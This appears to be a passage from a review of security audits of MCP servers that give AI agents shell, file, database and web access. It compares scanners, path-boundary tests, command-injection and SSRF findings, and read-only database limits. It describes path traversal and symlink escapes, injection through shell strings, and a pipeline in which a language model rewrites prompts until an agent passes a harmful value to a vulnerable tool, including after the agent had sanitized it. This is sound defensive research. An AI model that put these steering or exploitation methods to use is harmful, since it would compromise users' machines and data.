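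The study's best-known number is 687 tools that offer shell execution without access controls. Padilla identified these tools by matching their names and descriptions to terms such as `bash_execute`, `run_command` and `exec`. According to the paper's ethics section, input schemas confirmed the capability, and the tests submitted no commands other than harmless ones such as `echo`. The 687 figure therefore comes mainly from classifying tools by what live servers declare about them, and it has the weaknesses of that method.

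It is also a count of tools, although the paper's conclusion speaks of "hundreds" while discussing servers. Padilla's separate count of servers rated critical is more useful here, because the paper equates that rating with shell execution open to anyone:

| Run | Confirmed servers | Rated critical | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | 140 | 17 | 12% |
| 21 July | 464 | 41 | 9% |
| 24 July | 296 | 35 | 12% |

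Roughly one confirmed server in ten offered an open shell, judging by its contracts. The runs overlap and the paper gives no total of distinct critical servers, but its other figures allow an estimate. Of the 41 critical servers on 21 July, 32 were still running three days later. If those kept their rating, only three of the 35 critical servers on 24 July were new, which makes 44 across the two runs. The 17 from 18 July could add up to 17 more, so the total would be between 44 and 61, leaving out the first run, which did not record the rating. If these servers hold all 687 tools, each has 11 to 16 on average, so either some of them offer long lists of shell tools or the matching was loose.

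Critical servers also lasted longer. Nine of the 41 (22%) were gone after three days, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla suggests that the critical servers support agent workflows close to production, while many of the rest are short experiments.

The paper's discussion calls the 91.8% of tested servers without OAuth "unauthenticated servers", but some of them used fixed tokens or API keys. In the run of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call a tool without a credential. That is the better estimate of how many were open, though it may be low because some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess. If every critical server was among the 106, about two in five of the open servers offered a shell.

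These shares describe only remote servers that the search found and that responded. Censys, a company that scans the internet, listed about 21,000 MCP endpoints in May 2026, some 33 times as many as Padilla confirmed. The study did not include local servers.

### Eight scanners on the same servers

An and colleagues ran far more servers than anyone else described here. In their collection, MCPZoo, 37,288 servers start and respond, meaning that they completed the handshake and returned a valid tool list. The researchers checked 70 of these by hand, including by calling some harmless tools, and confirmed them all.

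Although the team started servers, it used a language model to sort about 370,000 tools by capability from their names, descriptions and schemas, not from their observed behavior. The model put 6.7% of the tools under command and script execution, a class that also includes database queries, and 9.9% under changing local files. Two researchers agreed with 96 of 100 sampled labels for servers and tools. As with Stein's labels, this agreement shows that people read the contracts the same way, but it is little evidence of what the tools do.

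The researchers then used the collection to test security scanners. They chose eight public scanners with more than 200 GitHub stars, one of which has two modes, making nine configurations in total. They ran them all on the same servers, with the same time limit and, where needed, the same language model. Seven configurations connect to a live server, and the paper calls these dynamic. Five of them only download what the server declares about itself. The other two call tools and use the replies as evidence rather than a log of system calls.

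The percentages in the table are shares of the servers that each scanner managed to process. The last two columns come from checks that the researchers made by hand and against known vulnerabilities.

| Scanner | Main evidence | Servers flagged | Flagged for command execution | Sampled alerts confirmed | Known vulnerable servers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPScan | Source code | 80.0% | 31.9% | 56 of 123 | 26 of 35 |
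| A.I.G, static mode | Source code | 43.3% | 18.9% | 49 of 86 | 16 of 34 |
| A.I.G, dynamic mode | Replies to tool calls | 61.0% | 6.3% | 13 of 125 | 2 of 34 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | Replies to tool calls | 0.5% | 0.2% | 57 of 77 | 0 of 26 |
| Agent-Scan | Declared contracts | 45.9% | 30.9% | 22 of 78 | 16 of 32 |
| mcp-armor | Declared contracts | 40.6% | 5.5% | 12 of 59 | 4 of 21 |
| MCP-Scanner | Declared contracts | 26.5% | 3.1% | 17 of 69 | 7 of 33 |
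| nova-proximity | Declared contracts | 8.8% | Not reported | 19 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| mcp-gateway | Declared contracts, reputation | 2.6% | 1.4% | 31 of 32 | 0 of 35 |

While 96.89% of the servers drew an alert from at least one scanner, none drew alerts from all eight. The first figure is high mostly because it combines nine sets of alerts. If those sets were independent, about 98.5% of servers would have received at least one alert.

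To measure agreement, the researchers used the Jaccard similarity. For two scanners that flag the sets of servers A and B, it is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of servers that both flag divided by the number that either flags. The average over all pairs was 15.66%, and for command execution alone it was 5.39%. Part of this is unavoidable. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 176 servers and MCPScan flagged 28,220, so even if MCPScan had flagged all 176, their similarity could not exceed 0.6%.

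MCPScan and A.I.G in dynamic mode agreed more than any other pair, at 47.8%. Two scanners that flagged servers at random at the same rates, 80% and 61%, would be expected to reach about 53%. The rates may differ a little on the servers that both scanners processed, but there is no sign here that the two were picking out the same dangerous servers.

To check the alerts by hand, the researchers sampled 100 servers that at least one scanner had flagged. Two reviewers examined each alert and ran the tool where possible. The researchers report an average precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 45.53%, with every scanner weighted equally. Pooling all 685 alerts gives 40%.

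The study also covered 38 servers with publicly registered vulnerabilities. On average, the scanners found 24.17% of the vulnerabilities they could be expected to find. MCPScan did best, with 26 of 35, but it flags 80% of all servers, and flagging at random at that rate would have caught about 28. The paper doesn't specify whether an alert had to identify the right flaw to count. If any alert was enough, MCPScan's result is no better than chance.

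Calling the tools did not make scanners more reliable. A.I.G's alerts were right 57% of the time when it read source code and 10% of the time when it probed a live server. An and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the language model that runs the probes. The model tends to assume a powerful attacker, many of its probes fail, and it may still treat a failed probe as evidence of risk. These results are not evidence against the approach behind mcp-sec-audit, which logs system calls and which nobody has tested at this scale.

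### What the disagreement does to published rates

The published share of "risky" servers depends heavily on the scanner used. In the same collection, MCPSafetyScanner would flag 0.5% of servers as risky and MCPScan would flag 80%. For command execution alone, the share ranges from 0.2% to 31.9%. Some of that spread arises because the researchers had to merge labels with different meanings into one category. The command execution category includes mcp-gateway's `sensitive_actions` label as well as MCPScan's labels for tool poisoning and malicious code.

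Average precision alone is not enough to correct such a rate. The true share is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*, where *b* is the share of unflagged servers that have the problem, so the first term alone gives a minimum. That minimum is about 36% for MCPScan (80% times 46%) and about 2.5% for mcp-gateway (2.6% times 97%). These figures are rough because precision counts alerts rather than servers, but they show how much two well-checked numbers for one population can differ. The researchers did not review a sample of servers that a given scanner had passed, so *b* is unknown, but mcp-gateway found none of 35 known vulnerable servers, which suggests that *b* is large for some scanners.

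The low precision should not be assumed to apply to counts of capabilities, because the reviewers accepted an alert only if it identified a concrete vulnerable behaviour or a reachable unsafe path. They rejected alerts based on broad capability alone. An alert on a shell tool that works as its developer intended would therefore count as false, even though the tool gives an agent a shell.

In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran Cisco's MCP-Scanner, one of the eight, on 33 local servers with 433 tools. It raised 27 alerts on ten servers, and Cankurt judged six of the alerts (22%) to be real concerns. That is close to the 25% that An and colleagues found for the same scanner, though the sample is small and Cankurt reviewed the alerts alone.

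Eight of the rejected alerts reported prompt injection because a server's descriptions contained instructions such as "You MUST call this function" before another one, which is ordinary documentation. Nine more concerned browser-devtools-mcp, a server that lets an agent control a browser. Its tools take screenshots, run JavaScript and open any address, and Cankurt rejected the alerts because the server is meant to do these things. An auditor counting capabilities would keep most of those nine, but would have to reject one triggered by the words "script tags" in the description of a tool that removes them.

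## Whether file access stays within its intended folder

Source code, declared contracts and system call logs can all show that a tool reads files. To show that it reads files it shouldn't, an auditor also has to know which folder it is supposed to stay in. Huang and colleagues, who got a planted credential out of `git_add`, wrote a program called MCP-FSD (Filesystem Scope Detection) that estimates each tool's intended folder and then tries to reach a file outside it. The study covers local servers, which run with the user's own permissions, and is mostly about reading files. An attack normally counts as a success when the server's reply contains the text of a forbidden file.

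### What counts as proof

By the team's definition, a tool exceeds its contract when an attacker who steers its arguments can cause a read or write outside B, the boundary that the contract and the deployment justify. Nobody can try every argument, so testing can't prove that a tool keeps to its boundary, but one call can prove that it doesn't. The researchers call such a call a disclosure witness. It consists of arguments *a* and a file *f* such that

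(*f*, read) ∈ E(*t*, *a*) and (*f*, read) ∉ B(*t*; *d*),

and the contents of *f* appear word for word in the reply. The call reads the file, the boundary doesn't allow that read, and the agent receives the text.

The condition on the reply makes the proof stricter than the definition. For example, a tool that opened an SSH key and returned only the number of lines would exceed its contract without producing a witness. `git_add` alone doesn't produce one either, because only `git_diff_staged` returns the text. The researchers therefore test the two calls in sequence.

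### Estimating the boundary

To estimate B, MCP-FSD collects the folders named in the launch configuration, the input schema fields that hold paths, and the tool's description. A language model uses these to draft a policy listing the folders the tool may use. The program then adds any paths in the tool's source code that the server needs to run, such as those for software libraries and system settings. Finally, it separates the folders the tool may read and write from those it may only read.

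For `git_add`, the policy allows reading and writing in the folder that holds the repository, and reading in the folders that hold the server's dependencies. Staging a file needs write access because it updates Git's index and database. The program plants the fake credential outside these folders, because reading it from a folder the server may read would not show that the server had broken the policy.

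This procedure can produce a policy that is too loose or too strict. If a handler opens the user's cloud credentials at a fixed path for no good reason, the program has to decide whether this is a runtime need, using evidence from the code under suspicion. If it wrongly decides that it is, the policy will allow the unneeded access. Conversely, a tool that should open any document the user names may get a policy covering only the working directory, and its ordinary reads elsewhere would then look like violations. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often either error occurs, and they leave expert-annotated boundaries to future work. They also leave for later a full account of the model versions and prompts, so another team can't yet repeat the drafting step exactly.

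The policy must also put some part of the disk out of bounds so that there is somewhere to plant the credential. MCP-FSD can therefore find a tool that reaches outside its folder, but it cannot confirm that a tool was never limited to a folder. *MCP-38* by Shen and colleagues calls this kind of missing limit broad directory access and gives the example of a tool that receives a whole home directory when it needs one subfolder. If the launch configuration names the home directory, MCP-FSD would probably treat that whole directory as the intended scope.

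### Three runs for each candidate

In MCP-FSD, a language model first reads each repository, finds the tools and their path arguments, traces how those arguments reach file operations, and notes whether the code checks them. A finding becomes a candidate for testing only if it belongs to an MCP tool, the tool's schema has an argument that holds a path, the reply could plausibly contain file text, and the server runs locally over stdio.

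For each candidate, a language model proposes ways of writing the forbidden path, starting from published examples of path traversal, and revises them after seeing the server's replies. It stops when an attempt returns the planted credential or when it has used up its attempts. Some tools accept only structured input, so the model hides the path inside a valid document, such as a Word file or a configuration for the infrastructure software Terraform. The program then makes three runs, resetting the files each time:

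| Request | Sandbox | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Planted credential, outside the boundary | Off | The reply contains the credential |
| Ordinary file, inside the boundary | On | The tool works and the sandbox denies nothing |
| Planted credential again | On | The reply does not contain the credential |

The old version of `git_add` passed all three, since it also staged and displayed an ordinary file inside the sandbox. The sandbox is a program called nono, which on a Mac uses the system's built-in confinement mechanism, Seatbelt. Some servers return an empty or harmless reply instead of an error. The researchers count this as containment, though they note that it doesn't show which operation the sandbox blocked.

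Nearly all the evidence of a flaw comes from the run without a sandbox. The planted credential lies outside the policy by design, so the repeated attack should fail whenever the sandbox works. The ordinary request shows that one normal call fits inside the policy. Neither result shows that the developer intended the boundary to be there. For example, a log viewer may need to read `/var/log`, while its estimated policy covers only the application's own folder. A test with a fake credential in `/var/log` could then give the expected result in all three runs, and the program would confirm a violation even though the tool was doing its job.

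Huang and colleagues also conclude from their confirmed cases that operating-system isolation reliably enforces these boundaries without disturbing normal use, but their design can't support that conclusion. They confirmed a case only if it passed all three runs, so they would have excluded any tool that the sandbox broke or whose attack got through, and they don't report how many they excluded. The experiment shows that the sandbox can contain these attacks, clearly so for `git_add`, but it gives no failure rate.

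### From 21,097 listings to 150 cases

| Stage | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue from nine registries | 21,097 | Listings |
| Start-up attempted | 7,222 | Servers |
| Tools sorted by a language model (triage) | 4,806 | Servers |
| Source code analysed | 4,292 | Servers |
| At least one suspected path flaw | 2,818 | Servers |
| Confirmed in three runs | 150 | Pairs of a tool and a policy |

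Most of the early losses occurred because the team tested only local, open-source servers with available code and excluded forks and archived projects. The catalogue had 17,919 open-source listings. Pulse MCP supplied 84% of the servers that started, so the later rows mostly cover Node and Python servers from that one registry.

The last two rows can't be used to calculate a rate because the researchers don't say how many candidates went through the three runs. The 150 cases that failed to keep to their boundary would be three quarters of 200 candidates but fewer than one in ten of 2,000. The researchers also don't say how many servers those cases came from, and a server with five file tools could supply five. Even if we knew the number of candidates, the rate would be inflated, because the filters deliberately pick tools that look likely to return a forbidden file.

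The individual cases are fairly solid demonstrations. In 136 of them, the program found the exact text of the planted credential in the reply without a sandbox and none of it in the reply with one. The other 14 rest on different evidence, such as a file the tool wrote or the output of an outside command-line program. A plain path was enough in 144 cases (96%), and the other six needed a specially prepared document, so an attacker wouldn't have needed much skill once the agent had accepted the injected instruction.

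### File powers that a server's label doesn't suggest

In the study's triage stage, a language model sorted the 4,806 servers into twelve functional categories, including FileSystem, CodeDev and KnowledgeRetrieval, and a server could belong to several. The model also flagged file-related calls, path inputs, file reads and file writes as signs of file capability.

| Result of triage | Servers | Share of 4,806 |
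|---|---|---|
| At least one file capability flag | 2,131 | 44.3% |
| FileSystem label | 1,345 | 28.0% |
| File capability flag without the FileSystem label | 787 | 16.4% |

Huang and colleagues call the 16.4% in the paper's abstract a coarse screening signal, and they had no independent labels to check it against. It can include servers that openly describe their file access but belong to another category. For example, a server that gives an agent long-term memory has to save its notes, and a coding tool has to open the project's code. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of servers that conceal their access to files.

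The signal also misses servers that deserve attention. Of the 2,131 flagged servers, 787 lack the FileSystem label and 1,344 have it, which is all but one of the labelled servers. None of those 1,344 can appear in the 16.4%, even if they let agents reach files outside the intended folder. The protocol's reference Filesystem server, which has had two serious containment flaws, would very likely fall in this group.

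The 44.3% is more useful for estimating how many servers have file access, because it doesn't depend on the category. It is well above the 24% that Li and colleagues found by matching file functions in the code of servers on MCP Market. The samples and tests both differ. Triage can flag a server for a path argument alone, while a source scan that skips installed packages will miss a server that handles its files through a library.

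### How a folder check fails

The language model read the source code and produced 10,304 findings on the 2,818 flagged servers, nearly four per server. The quarter of repositories with the most findings accounted for 52.5% of the total. In 36.4% of the findings, the code had no path check. Another 61.6% fell under four rules for checks that an attacker can get around, and the remaining findings, about 2%, fell under rules that the model proposed itself.

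A path check can go wrong because the same file can have many names. Suppose a server should serve only `/home/ana/notes`, and this folder contains `link`, a symbolic link (a file system entry that stands for another location) to Ana's `.ssh` folder. The table shows how four versions of the check handle three requests that they should reject. All the paths begin with `/home/ana/`.

| Check | `notes/../.ssh/id_rsa` | `notes-private/diary.txt` | `notes/link/id_rsa` |
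|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first characters of the path as written | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Work out `..`, then compare the first characters | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Work out `..`, then compare whole folder names | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Work out `..` and links, then compare whole folder names | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

MCP-FSD's prefix-matching rule covers checks that compare characters instead of folder names. Another rule covers blacklists, which look for forbidden text in the request. For example, a filter that deletes `../` once turns `....//` into `../`. A third rule covers paths supplied through web addresses. The last covers a race that defeats even the method in the bottom row of the table. The server checks a path and opens the file a moment later, and in between, another program can replace a folder with a link.

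Only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases got past an explicit check in the source code, and the other 112, about three quarters, apparently had no such check. The 61.6% alone would suggest that most developers of these servers try to confine file access and do it badly. Some of this gap comes from the web address rule, which includes findings that don't disclose local files. The filters may account for more of it, and a missing check is also easier to exploit than a faulty one. The researchers compared their classifier for faulty checks with hand labels on 297 findings, and 95.3% of the faulty checks it identified were correct. That supports the sorting of the code, but it doesn't show that an attacker can use each fault. The missing checks are probably the better place to look first.

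Python findings are more likely than Node findings to concern a missing check rather than a faulty one. Node files contain 54.3% of all the findings and Python files 42.6%, but Python has 53.8% of the missing checks, while Node has between 57% and 63% of the findings under each rule for faulty checks. From these shares, we estimate that about 46% of the Python findings concern a missing check, compared with at most 31% of the Node findings. We can't tell from this which language is safer, because the paper doesn't report how many tools in each language handled paths correctly.

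Huang and colleagues attribute the Node pattern to the protocol's TypeScript software kit, which has no built-in function for keeping a path inside a folder, so developers write their own. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. The Python kit now has such a function, `safe_join`, described in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*. Given a base folder and a requested path, it rejects absolute paths, resolves `..` and any links, and raises an error if the result lies outside the base. These checks match the bottom row of the table, but according to the documentation they hold only at the moment they run. If other programs may change the folder at the same time, the server also needs protection when it opens the file.

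Model Context Protocol's *URI templates and path safety* describes automatic checks that reject `..` escapes and absolute paths before a server's own code runs. The page describes these checks for resources, which are items that a client reads by address, but not for tool arguments. A developer who writes a Python file tool still has to remember to call the kit's `safe_join` function.

### Two flaws in the reference Filesystem server

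The mistakes in the table also occur in well-known projects. The protocol's reference Filesystem server had the prefix fault, CVE-2025-53110, which Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* traces to a `.startsWith` comparison in the function that validated paths. The author noticed this on a quick reading of the public code.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in the code-hosting company's vulnerability database, describes a related flaw in which a link inside an allowed folder could give access to files outside it. An attacker needs such a link to exist, but a project that the user downloads can contain one. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported both flaws, and version 2025.7.1 fixed them.

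GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives the prefix fault a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, while NVD's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a score of 7.3 from GitHub under a newer version of the scoring system. Each score rates a single flaw under assumptions about how an attacker would use it, so an audit can't add scores up to measure how exposed the ecosystem is.

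Huang and colleagues tested MCP-FSD on these flaws, which were already known, and its rules caught the faulty patterns. Similar mistakes continue to appear elsewhere. *CVE-2026-7400* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a third-party file server whose function `is_path_allowed` allowed path traversal. The function's name could have convinced users that the server limited file access.

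### One server, four repairs

The Git server shows how a limit can hold for one tool and fail for the next. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists four flaws:

| What went wrong | First repaired version | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| `git_init` could create a repository in any folder | 2025.9.25 | Maintainers removed the tool |
| Calls could name a repository outside the one set at launch | 2025.12.18 | The server compares the two paths after following links |
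| `git_diff` and `git_checkout` accepted command-line options as arguments, which could overwrite files | 2025.12.18 | The server rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen and checks that the rest name something in Git |
| `git_add` could stage files from outside the repository | 2026.1.14 | Git's own program does the staging |

The intended boundary is clearest for the flaw in the launch setting, because an operator could set it by starting the server with `--repository` and a path. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server didn't check that the repositories named in later calls were within that path. An auditor who read the configuration would have recorded a limit that the code didn't enforce.

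The 2025.12.18 fix enforced the `--repository` setting for repository paths, but neither the server nor GitPython checked the file paths passed to `git_add`. Until the next fix, even a server that enforced the setting could expose an SSH key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) adds that the stolen contents could also reach a remote host in a commit the next time someone pushed the repository.

`git_init` needed a different remedy because the agent could use it to create the boundary itself. The maintainers removed the tool rather than limiting it to a workspace, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains that the server is meant to work only with existing repositories. Removal is probably the sounder choice for a tool that most users can do without, since it leaves no check to get wrong.

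The `git_init` and `git_add` flaws are two of the 13 findings that the paper's team disclosed to developers. The other 11 were still waiting for a repair or a CVE number when the team closed its records. Only `git_add` went through the three runs. Yarden Porat first reported `git_init`, and one of the paper's authors wrote the repair. In choosing the 13, the team preferred cases where the developer had tried to impose a limit or had publicly promised one, because the developer could repair these without waiting for a change to the protocol.

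### Writing outside the folder

The definition includes writes as well as reads, but the tests hardly covered writes. The filters prioritized tools that return file contents over tools that only write, and the main test looks for a credential in the reply. A tool that adds a line to `.bashrc` might reply only that it saved the file. An auditor has to compare the disk before and after the call to catch this.

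Huang and colleagues tested a server called mcp-architect, which saves project data under a storage folder. The server builds the file's path by joining that folder to an argument called `projectId`, and it doesn't check the result. When the researchers supplied a `projectId` that led out of the folder, the server wrote a marker file outside it. When the server ran inside the sandbox, the operating system blocked the write.

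They also reported a problem in the Memory server, which could write injected settings to disk if an attacker controlled the path it received at launch. That is a demanding condition, because someone who can change a server's launch settings can usually do worse. The maintainers accepted a fix without registering a CVE. These examples show that uncontrolled writes happen but not how often, although a write to the right file can give an attacker a shell, which a read can't do by itself.

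### A scope field for each tool

Better path checks would fix individual servers, and adding a containment function to the TypeScript kit would reach many at once. Clients would still not know in advance which folders a tool may access, so Huang and colleagues propose an `fs_scope` field to declare them. The field could use MCP-FSD's format, which has one list of folders for reading and writing and another for reading only. For the Git server, an entry might list the repository as writable and the server's libraries as read-only.

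The server would declare its scope, and the client could enforce it by running the server in a sandbox with the same limits. The protocol's deprecated roots, by contrast, came from the client, and the server could disregard them. If an honest developer made a mistake in a path check, the sandbox would still limit file access. A dishonest or careless developer could declare the whole home directory, but the user would see the request, and an auditor could count such requests without guessing what each developer intended.

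Enforcing a separate scope for each tool would be harder than the proposal suggests. An operating-system sandbox confines a whole process, and one process normally runs all of a server's tools, so the client would have to either start a separate process for each tool or apply the combined scope of all of them. Under the combined scope, `git_diff_staged`, which only needs to read the repository, would also have permission to write to it, because `git_add` does. The combined scope would still have kept Ana's SSH keys out of reach, provided that no tool's scope included them.

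## Limits on commands, database queries and outbound requests

An auditor can easily test a folder limit by planting a file outside the folder and trying to open it. Commands, queries and web requests need other kinds of limits, such as a list of permitted programs, a database account with few rights or a list of permitted sites. The server can enforce these limits by inspecting the agent's text before acting on it, or it can leave enforcement to another system, such as a database that checks which tables the account may read. Inspection is more fragile because, as with path checks, the same action can be written in many ways.

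### Following an input to a command

Suppose the developer of the ten-line server adds a tool that shows the history of a Git branch:

```python
@server.tool()
def branch_log(branch: str) -> str:
    command = "git log " + branch
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
```

The developer wants the agent to choose only a branch. But `shell=True` passes the finished text to a shell, which treats a semicolon as the end of a command. If the agent's text contains a semicolon, the shell runs whatever follows it as a new command. This flaw is called command injection.

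Taint analysis looks for such flaws by tracing an input through the code. It marks `branch` as tainted because the agent supplies it. The next line joins `branch` to `"git log "` and stores the result in `command`, which becomes tainted too. The last line passes `command` to `subprocess.run`, which the analysis lists as a sink, a place where an input reaches a sensitive operation. The analysis then checks for a sanitizer between them, such as a function that quotes the text so that the shell reads it as one word. It finds none and reports the path from `branch` to `subprocess.run`.

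Taint analysis does not flag `disk_space`, which always runs the same command, so it avoids one of the main errors of a scan for function names. It flags both `run_command` and `branch_log`, because the agent's text reaches a shell in both. The two paths don't show that the developer meant `branch_log` to display branches and `run_command` to run any command.

How much power `branch_log` gives away depends on how it starts Git:

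| How the tool starts Git | What the agent's text can do |
|---|---|
| One string, passed to a shell | Start any program |
| A list, `["git", "log", branch]`, without a shell | Choose a branch or set one of Git's own options |
| The same list, after checking that the branch exists | Choose a branch |

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) rates the list form as the strongest of three defences common in the server code it studied, ahead of allowlists and path checks. The list form runs the command without a shell, so semicolons lose their special meaning. But Git can still read the supplied text as an option, and one `git log` option writes the output to a file. The reference Git server's `git_diff` had this type of flaw.

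For a tool like `run_command`, the usual limit is a list of allowed commands. If the server checks only the first word against the list and then passes the whole text to a shell, an agent can add a second command that isn't on the list. Even without a shell, the agent can do anything the listed programs allow. `find` can run a command on every file it finds, and `npm` runs scripts defined in the project's own files. An auditor can often find the list in the source code but also needs to know what each program on it can do. To test the limit, the auditor can request a harmless command that is not on the list, then a listed command with a harmless one attached, and check the system call log to see which programs started.

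### VIPER-MCP's scan of 39,884 repositories

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP to find command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws, and to show that text can steer an agent into triggering them. In SSRF, an attacker gets a server to contact addresses that the attacker can't reach directly. They searched GitHub for MCP keywords, removed forks, clients and documentation, and kept 39,884 servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. VIPER-MCP lists 93 sinks for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python.

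An ordinary taint alert gives only a file and a line, so a second pass identifies the tool that contains the flaw. A language model then writes plausible requests meant to make an agent call that tool with a harmful value. An agent connected to the running server receives each request, while hooks in the server record calls to the sinks. If the agent chooses the wrong tool, the program rewrites the request. If it chooses the right tool but the value doesn't reach the sink, the program changes the value. In the large scan, Sun and colleagues counted a finding only if the agent called the intended tool, the value reached the sink and the call had a visible effect. This standard is stricter than that of the file tests on `git_add`, which began at the tool call and assumed the agent would make it.

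The scan confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE numbers by the time of the paper. These were 34 command injections, 24 path traversals and nine SSRF flaws, counting one entry with two labels under both. One of the 67 was in bytebot, a project with about 11,000 stars that lets an agent operate a desktop inside a container. Its tool `computer_write_file` put the file path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights, so a crafted path gave an attacker full control of the container. An auditor relying on the contract would have labelled it a file-writing tool.

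In total, the scan found 0.27 flaws per hundred repositories. Hou and colleagues, who also traced inputs through server code, confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 15,452 repositories, or 0.76 per hundred. Both rates are minimums. VIPER-MCP can confirm a flaw only in a server that starts, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many did. If only a quarter had started, the rate among those would be only about 1 per hundred. VIPER-MCP also ignores SQL injection, the database counterpart of command injection.

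To estimate how many flaws VIPER-MCP misses, the team tested it on 130 servers with known flaws, and it triggered a flaw in 120 of them (92%). But VIPER-MCP had originally found the flaws in 67 of the 130. If it triggered a flaw in all 67, it did so in 53 of the other 63, or 84%.

The result also depends on the language models that write and judge the attacks. In a separate experiment on the same 130 servers, the program triggered flaws in up to 88 with GPT-5.4-mini but in no more than two with Claude Haiku 4.5, because the latter refused to write the attacks. A low count therefore doesn't always mean the servers are safe.

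The agent itself also made attacks harder. In one case that Sun and colleagues describe, it kept rewriting a suspicious value into a harmless one, and the program needed seven rounds to get the value through unchanged. An auditor shouldn't record this as a scope, since another model might pass the value on at the first attempt.

### Why published rates of command injection differ

| Study | Repositories | Rate | What it counted |
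|---|---|---|---|
| Securin | About 2,500 | 70% | Command injection that the company calls exploitable |
| TrendAI | 9,695 | At most 4.9% | Command injection that language models found in the code |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | At most 0.27% | Three kinds of flaw, each confirmed through an agent |

The security company Securin reports live, exploitable command injection in 1,770 repositories, but it probably counted many servers where the agent's text never reaches a shell. A server that never starts a process can't have a command injection, and Li and colleagues found system calls of any kind in only 48% of the servers they scanned, though the two collections and methods differ. Simple rules can easily flag servers that aren't vulnerable. *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers* describes a scanner with 14 text patterns that produced 862 findings, about 45 per server. Most were judged false after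 a manual check of every finding.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* lists 476 command injection issues. One server can have several, so they affect at most 4.9% of the collection. The issues come from an earlier sweep by the same company, which Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes. An agent running on Google's Gemini model read the code and flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. The team then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which upheld 438, or 19%, and people reviewed those by hand. Because that agent rejected about four fifths of the sample, the true share of affected servers may be well below 4.9%.

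### Read-only databases

Limits on a database tool can apply to the query's text, the transaction it runs in, or the account that runs it. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. PostgreSQL can make a transaction read-only. In the table, the first two limits apply to an account that owns the whole database, and each query is sent as a single statement.

| Query | Text must begin with `SELECT` or `WITH` | Read-only transaction | Account that can only read `orders` |
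|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `SELECT * FROM salaries` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| `WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM gone` | Runs and deletes the orders | Refused | Refused |

The text check fails on the last query because PostgreSQL allows a deletion inside a query that appears only to read data. Blocking the word `DELETE` would stop this query, but a `SELECT` can also call a stored function that changes data. A read-only transaction blocks both if the server accepts only one statement at a time. If it accepts several, the agent can include a statement that ends the transaction, and any statements after that run with the account's full rights.

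A restricted account is the best of the three because the database checks every access, however the agent writes the query. It is also the only one in the table that limits what an agent can read. A server described as read-only may still give an agent every customer record, and injected text can exploit that access.

Audits have trouble detecting this limit because it belongs to an account in the user's database, not to the server. Running the server doesn't reveal it either, because the auditor has to supply a test database and an account, so the test measures the rights the auditor chose. An audit can establish whether the server has its own read-only mode, whether that mode is on by default, and whether it withstands queries like the last one in the table.

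There is no sound figure for the share of database servers that lack such a mode. The security company Straiker reports that database and file system tools make up 58% of the tools it considers dangerous, but that figure doesn't show how many of the database tools can write. TrendAI reports 211 SQL injection issues, on at most 2.2% of the servers it studied, but SQL injection is a different problem. It occurs when a tool like `get_order` is supposed to insert an order number into a fixed query, but the agent's text changes the query itself. `query_database` gives the agent more power than `get_order`, but it isn't open to injection because it accepts whole queries by design.

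### Permitted sites and internal addresses

A tool that fetches web pages can have a list of permitted sites or a rule against contacting internal addresses, which exist only inside a private network or on the machine itself. Blocking internal addresses protects the network around the server, but an agent can still send a stolen key to an attacker's public website. A short list of permitted sites can prevent both kinds of request, but an agent could still leak the key through a permitted site that lets strangers receive data, as many file-sharing and code-hosting sites do.

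The website OpenClawAI describes a test by BlueRock Security in which researchers used Microsoft's MarkItDown server to reach an internal address on Amazon's cloud where a machine looks up its own access credentials. On a laptop, internal addresses may include a home router or a development database the user is running.

Checks on web addresses fail much as path checks do. A server that permits any name ending in `example.com` also permits `notexample.com`. An approved site can redirect the server to an internal address, so the server has to repeat the check after every redirect. A race like the one for files can also occur, in which the server looks up a site's name and approves the public address it gets, but a second lookup returns an internal address. To prevent this, the server must connect to the same address it checked. Operators can also route all of a server's traffic through a proxy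 that permits only certain sites, which works even if the server's own checks are wrong.

In source code, it is important to check which part of the address the agent controls. A weather tool may add a city name to the end of a fixed address, while `fetch_url` takes the whole address from the agent. A taint rule that treats any agent text in an address as dangerous will report both. To test a running server, an auditor can set up one web server on the internet and another inside the test network, ask the tool to fetch a page from each, and see which requests arrive. Fetching an approved address that redirects to the internal server would test whether a redirect can bypass the address check.

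As with databases, there is no sound figure for the share of servers that fetch arbitrary addresses. OpenClawAI reports that BlueRock found 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF, but this is a screening result, not a confirmed rate. TrendAI's 422 SSRF issues affect at most 4.4% of the servers it examined. Neither figure measures that share, because a tool that fetches any public page but blocks internal addresses has no SSRF flaw. Such a tool can still bring in injected text and send out private data.

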